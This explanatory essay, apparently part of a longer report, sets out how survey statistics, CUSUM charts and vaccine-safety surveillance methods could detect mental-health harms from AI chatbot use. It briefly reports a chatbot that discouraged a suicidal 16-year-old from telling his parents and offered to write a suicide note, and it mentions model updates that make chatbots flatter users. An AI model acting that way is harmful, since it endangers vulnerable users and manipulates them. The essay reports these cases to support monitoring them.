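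### Why surveys can't find rare harms

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a severe psychiatric crisis in an ordinary year, and that some kind of chatbot use doubles the risk for 2% of people. In a population of a million, 1,000 people would have a crisis without any chatbot effect. The 20,000 exposed people have 40 crises instead of 20, so the total rises to 1,020. A yearly count of about 1,000 typically varies by about 32 through chance, so the extra 20 would not stand out.

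To have an 80% chance of detecting the 2% rise in the total, researchers would need about 39 million people in each period. They would then expect about 39,200 crises before the change and 784 more after it, which is 2.8 times the difference of about 280 that typically arises between two such counts by chance. The Nordic registers together cover only about 28 million people. The United States has enough people, but a new rule for coding diagnoses could easily change the total by more than 2%.

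If researchers knew who was exposed, they would need a population about 50 times smaller. They could detect the doubling in roughly 800,000 people by comparing the 16,000 or so who were exposed with the rest. But no register records chatbot use, and nobody will survey 800,000 people about it.

A case-control study starts with people who have had the crisis. Researchers choose similar people who haven't, and ask both groups about their earlier chatbot use. In this example, about 2% of the comparison group would have been exposed, compared with 3.9% of the patients. About 1,200 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference, and a region of 1.2 million people would have enough patients within a year.

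*Ten years of vaccinovigilance in Italy* describes a case-control study of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after flu vaccination. Researchers in seven regions found that vaccination was associated with about twice the risk (interval 1.1 to 3.9 times). That range is wide, but it was more informative than what a household survey could have provided.

Vaccination records have dates, however, while reports of chatbot use may depend on memory, and patients and families looking for a cause may remember use that other people forget. Early psychosis could also lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night. A study of psychosis would therefore need dated chat histories from before the first symptoms, and would have to account for patients who refuse to share them.

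Someone has to suspect a connection before such a study can be designed, and the suspicion often starts with a few clinicians. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* recounts how individual case reports in Israel and the United States first linked Covid-19 vaccines to heart inflammation in young men. Researchers then compared the number of cases with the expected number and checked the link in large health databases. Routinely asking new patients with psychosis about AI could start the same process.

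Some vaccine safety studies monitor data almost as it arrives. For chatbots, this method would suit sudden changes, such as a model update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, better than gradual dependence. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 such studies of vaccines and found none of any other kind of medicine. Gandhi and colleagues, who work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, think this is because a vaccination happens on one day and its side effects usually follow soon afterwards. Chatbot use continues for years, and its effects may develop slowly.

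### How large an effect would matter

People disagree about whether a shift of 0.05 SD is worth worrying about. Those who think it is can point to the number of people it would push past a clinical cutoff. Suppose 10% of adults score above the cutoff for probable depression and everyone's score rises by 0.05 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the cutoff rises to about 10.9%. In a country with 100 million adults, that is about 900,000 more people, although hardly anyone would have noticed a change in themselves. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this argument about blood pressure and other risks in the 1980s.

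The opposing view is that effects this small are too easy to produce by accident. A slightly different sample, a reworded introduction or an unmeasured confounder could each move an average by 0.05 SD. Even a real effect of this size may be trivial next to other things in people's lives. By Braghieri and colleagues' comparison for Facebook, 0.05 SD is about an eighth of the effect of losing a job. People may also gain enough learning or free time that they would gladly accept a small loss in mood.

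Both sides are partly talking about an average, and very different changes can produce the same average. A rise of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone got slightly worse, or that 5% of people got worse by a full standard deviation. In the second case, the share above the cutoff would rise to about 11.4%, and the people affected would notice. General advice or a change to the product's default settings might suit the first case, but the second calls for finding and helping a particular group. Surveys should therefore report the average, the share of people above fixed cutoffs, and the number of people whose scores changed a lot.

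An average effect of 0.05 SD deserves attention if it persists and appears in several countries, but finding it in one survey is a poor basis for a ban.

### Watching an indicator month by month

Comparing two distant years wastes the data in between. Factories have long used a cumulative-sum chart to notice that a machine has drifted, and a survey office could use one for loneliness or low mood. The chart adds up small deviations that would mean little individually:

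*C this month = C last month + y − k, or 0 if that is negative*

Here *y* is how far this month's average lies above the baseline, in units of its usual month-to-month variation. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating, and is usually half the shift that researchers want to detect. The office raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold, *h*. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls, which would be improvements in the case of loneliness.

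The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 5, in which the true average rises after the seventh value.

| Value number | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.14 | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at the twelfth value. The simpler rule, which waits for a single value at least 3 units from the baseline, raises no alarm on these values. With these settings, a false alarm occurs on average once in 465 periods. A shift of one unit takes about 10 periods to detect, and a shift of half a unit takes 38. The simpler rule takes 44 periods to detect a one-unit shift.

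Suppose the survey office spreads its 10,000 interviews evenly over the year, at about 833 a month. With the same design effect, sampling alone would make the monthly average vary by about 0.04 SD, which is one unit on the chart. The office would detect a sudden shift of 0.04 SD in about 10 months and a shift of 0.02 SD in a little over three years. With one wave a year, 10 periods would take 10 years.

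A gradual effect takes longer to detect. If loneliness rose steadily by 0.02 SD a year, the sum would cross the threshold after about 29 months, ignoring chance variation. By then, average loneliness would have risen by nearly 0.05 SD.

These waiting times assume that the baseline is exactly right. If the office estimated it from only 12 months of data, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 units, and the chart would add that error again every month. The office also has to remove seasonal patterns, such as low mood in winter, and any trend that began before AI, which is another reason to collect several years of early data.

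Disease surveillance shows how much the settings matter. *Using laboratory-based surveillance data for prevention* (1997) used cumulative sums to look for *Salmonella* outbreaks in US laboratory reports and found anywhere from none to all of the known outbreaks, depending on the state. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a system for animal disease whose designers decided they could accept one false alarm every 52 weeks, then set the threshold to match. According to *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance*, health workers in the Chinese city of Tianjin confirmed a school flu outbreak only after two alarms in a row. Waiting for a second alarm delays confirmation by a day in a daily system and by a year in an annual survey.

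### Fifty indicators and at least one false alarm

AI could affect many things, and the more of them researchers track, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. If they test 50 independent indicators at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they have about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^50) and will get 2.5 on average. Real indicators are correlated, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters. A sample that happened to include unusually many unhappy people could raise measured depression, anxiety and loneliness together, which would look like strong evidence of a real change.

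The simplest remedy is to name a few indicators in advance. Researchers can keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% by dividing that 5% among the indicators, but each indicator then needs stronger evidence. In the survey of 10,000 people per wave, the smallest detectable change would rise from 0.049 SD with one indicator to 0.059 SD with five and 0.072 SD with fifty. Researchers who name five of the fifty can still explore the other 45 for ideas, as long as they don't announce the results as alarms.

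Testing the same indicator every month also makes a false alarm more likely. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that monitors the health records of millions of people, deals with this by setting one threshold for the whole period, so that all the planned tests together have a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes a problem with the system's original test, which compared "no extra risk" with one preset increase. If a vaccine raised risk by 20%, a test designed to find a 20% increase would raise an alarm, but a test designed to find a doubling would lead researchers to conclude that the vaccine was safe. The system's researchers replaced it with a test for any increase. A registered threshold for AI should likewise be published with the smallest effect it could detect, or people will take the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

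Even careful rules leave many false alarms. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Datalink monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes named in advance. Nine of the ten alarms in three years were false. The causes included changes in diagnostic coding, poor comparison groups, imprecise background rates and chance. The real alarm showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures in young children as separate injections, and US officials changed their advice.

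Most uses of a baseline compare current rates with those from an earlier period, a method that is particularly prone to false alarms. In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested it on 93 outcomes that the vaccines under study should not affect. The method sometimes overstated the risk by as much as 100%, according to *Vaccine Surveillance Method in Observational Data*, a summary from OHDSI, the research network behind the study. One of the researchers advises treating any such alarm as probably false until a stronger study confirms it.

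Outcomes that the exposure can't affect, called negative controls, can also correct the threshold. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used outcomes such as a bruised toe. If vaccinated people seem to bruise their toes more often, the comparison is biased. The researchers measured how widely such false effects varied and included that variation in the test:

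*test score = (estimate − average bias) ÷ √(spread of bias² + standard error²)*

For AI, good negative controls would be outcomes from before 2022, such as a 2019 depression score, because AI can't have affected them. Suppose heavy AI users in 2027 are 0.06 SD lonelier than similar non-users, with a standard error of 0.02. The ordinary test score is 3, above the usual threshold of 1.96. But suppose the same comparison, run on 20 negative controls, gives false differences that average zero with a spread of 0.04 SD. The corrected score is then 0.06 ÷ √(0.04² + 0.02²), or about 1.3, which is well below the threshold. In the vaccine data, Schuemie and colleagues found that correcting for bias mattered more than correcting for repeated testing.

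The correction also makes real harms easier to miss. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) planned to report how soon each method detected 80% of the simulated harms. Almost no method reached that target within the study period, so they lowered it to 50%. They conclude that detecting weak effects may require accepting more false alarms.

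Repeating the study in a second country helps guard against both chance findings and local bias. If each country has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of both having one on the same indicator is 0.25%. However, two studies that each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will both detect it only 64% of the time. Researchers should compare the changes within each country rather than the levels. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest* found that recorded rates of the same conditions differed widely across databases in eight countries. The most useful second country would have taken up AI at a different time, because a pandemic or worldwide recession could cause the same false alarm everywhere.

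### What might move first

An early indicator is useful if it changes before the outcome that people care about. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), a small one-year follow-up study, provides the best direct evidence so far on what comes before trouble with AI. The researchers recontacted 149 US adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment in summer 2024, and 114 of them answered a new survey. It covered problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives.

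People who were more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use in 2025. Those whose overall motivation was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.37 points higher for problematic use on a scale from 1 to 5. The four motives did not differ detectably in how well they predicted problems. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

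Few people reported much problematic use, with only seven scoring above the middle of the scale and nobody averaging 4 or more, so there was little to predict. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025, so some people may already have had the problem when they described their motives. This missing baseline matters more here than the small sample. Problematic use probably correlates with emotional use partly because the original problematic-use scale covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

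Loneliness, impulsivity and earlier mental health conditions did not predict problematic use, but a study of 114 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.26 or larger. Suh and colleagues rightly call this result inconclusive, but they later warn against blaming personal characteristics as if it were conclusive. Of the 35 people who didn't return for the follow-up, 74% had had a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who did. The experiment had asked some participants to discuss emotional topics with a chatbot every day, but the follow-up could have detected a lasting effect of these conversations only if it exceeded about half a standard deviation.

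The study still gives a good reason to ask people why they use AI, because the question is easy to add to a survey and their reasons can't be inferred from minutes of use. A few other indicators also seem worth watching.

| Indicator | What a change might show | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI to manage their feelings | Growing reliance, or better access to comfort | Less embarrassment about admitting it |
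| Failed attempts to cut down | Loss of control | News coverage of "AI addiction" |
| Whom people last asked for help with a personal problem | Chatbots replacing human support or adding to it | Longer waits for counselling |
| Time from first symptoms to first treatment | Chatbots delaying care or encouraging it | The number of clinics |
| Questions skipped in a short supervised test | Less willingness to keep trying | Duller questions |

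Time to treatment may be the most valuable measure for young people at risk. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect suicide risk or the use of treatment. In most existing studies, researchers send chatbots invented messages and grade the replies. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers support by text message, worry that a sympathetic chatbot could make young people feel they have had enough help. But they also cite a survey in which 3% of student users said an AI companion had stopped them from attempting suicide.

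They propose following adolescents recently hospitalized for suicidal thoughts, using short surveys several times a day and, where possible, their chat transcripts. This would also avoid much of the problem with rare outcomes. If 30% of these patients would normally have another crisis within a few months, researchers could detect a rise to 40% with about 350 people in each group. The result would apply to very vulnerable teenagers, and researchers might learn little from it about anyone else.

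### Acting early or waiting

In drug safety, an alarm can come too late or too early. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, left the US market in 2004, but some researchers argue that its risk to the heart was visible up to four years earlier. Thousands of patients kept taking it in the meantime. In 2005, a few reports linked a new meningitis vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome. Davis recounts that the Datalink found no sign of extra risk and that vaccination continued. If officials had stopped it because of the reports, teenagers would have gone without protection because of a harm that the monitoring data did not show.

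The choice depends on how likely the harm is to be real and on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that the harm is real, waiting has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of delay, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when:

*p > cost of false alarm ÷ (cost of false alarm + cost of delay)*

If one alarm in ten is real, as in the Datalink's first three years, acting makes sense only if delaying the response to a real alarm would do more than nine times as much harm as responding to a false one. A reminder to take a break after two hours with a companion chatbot could easily meet that threshold. A ban on such chatbots for adults probably would not, because people who depend on one for comfort would lose it, and some might move to a product with fewer safeguards.

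The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest when a product spreads quickly and the possible harm is hard to reverse. A company can change a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a day, while the monthly chart might take a year to show the effect. For the rarest harms, firm statistical evidence may never come, but some decisions don't need it. Zuromski and colleagues describe the death of a 16-year-old whose chatbot had discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and had offered to write a suicide note. A company should fix that behaviour even if it happens only once, whatever the baseline data show.

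People who would rather wait can point to the nine false alarms. Gandhi and colleagues describe another, in which a shingles vaccine at first seemed to raise the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome fivefold, but the increase did not last as more data came in. Repeated false alarms about AI would make people less likely to believe a real one. If a government restricts a product for everyone at once, researchers also lose the comparison group that could have shown whether the restriction was needed.

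Whether to wait for more data before responding to an alarm depends partly on how long the wait would be. Waiting three months for more data from a monthly survey does little harm, but the next PISA results could be four years away. When an alarm can't be checked soon, the case for a cheap, temporary measure is stronger, and the case for paying for faster data is very strong.

Governments and companies could also agree in advance how to respond to each alarm. A first alarm might trigger only a check of the data and the negative controls. If data from a second country confirmed the effect, a regulator could require a reversible change, such as turning off a feature for under-18s, in randomly chosen regions first. Comparing those regions with the rest would show whether the change helped. The rule could expire after a year unless the evidence supported keeping it.
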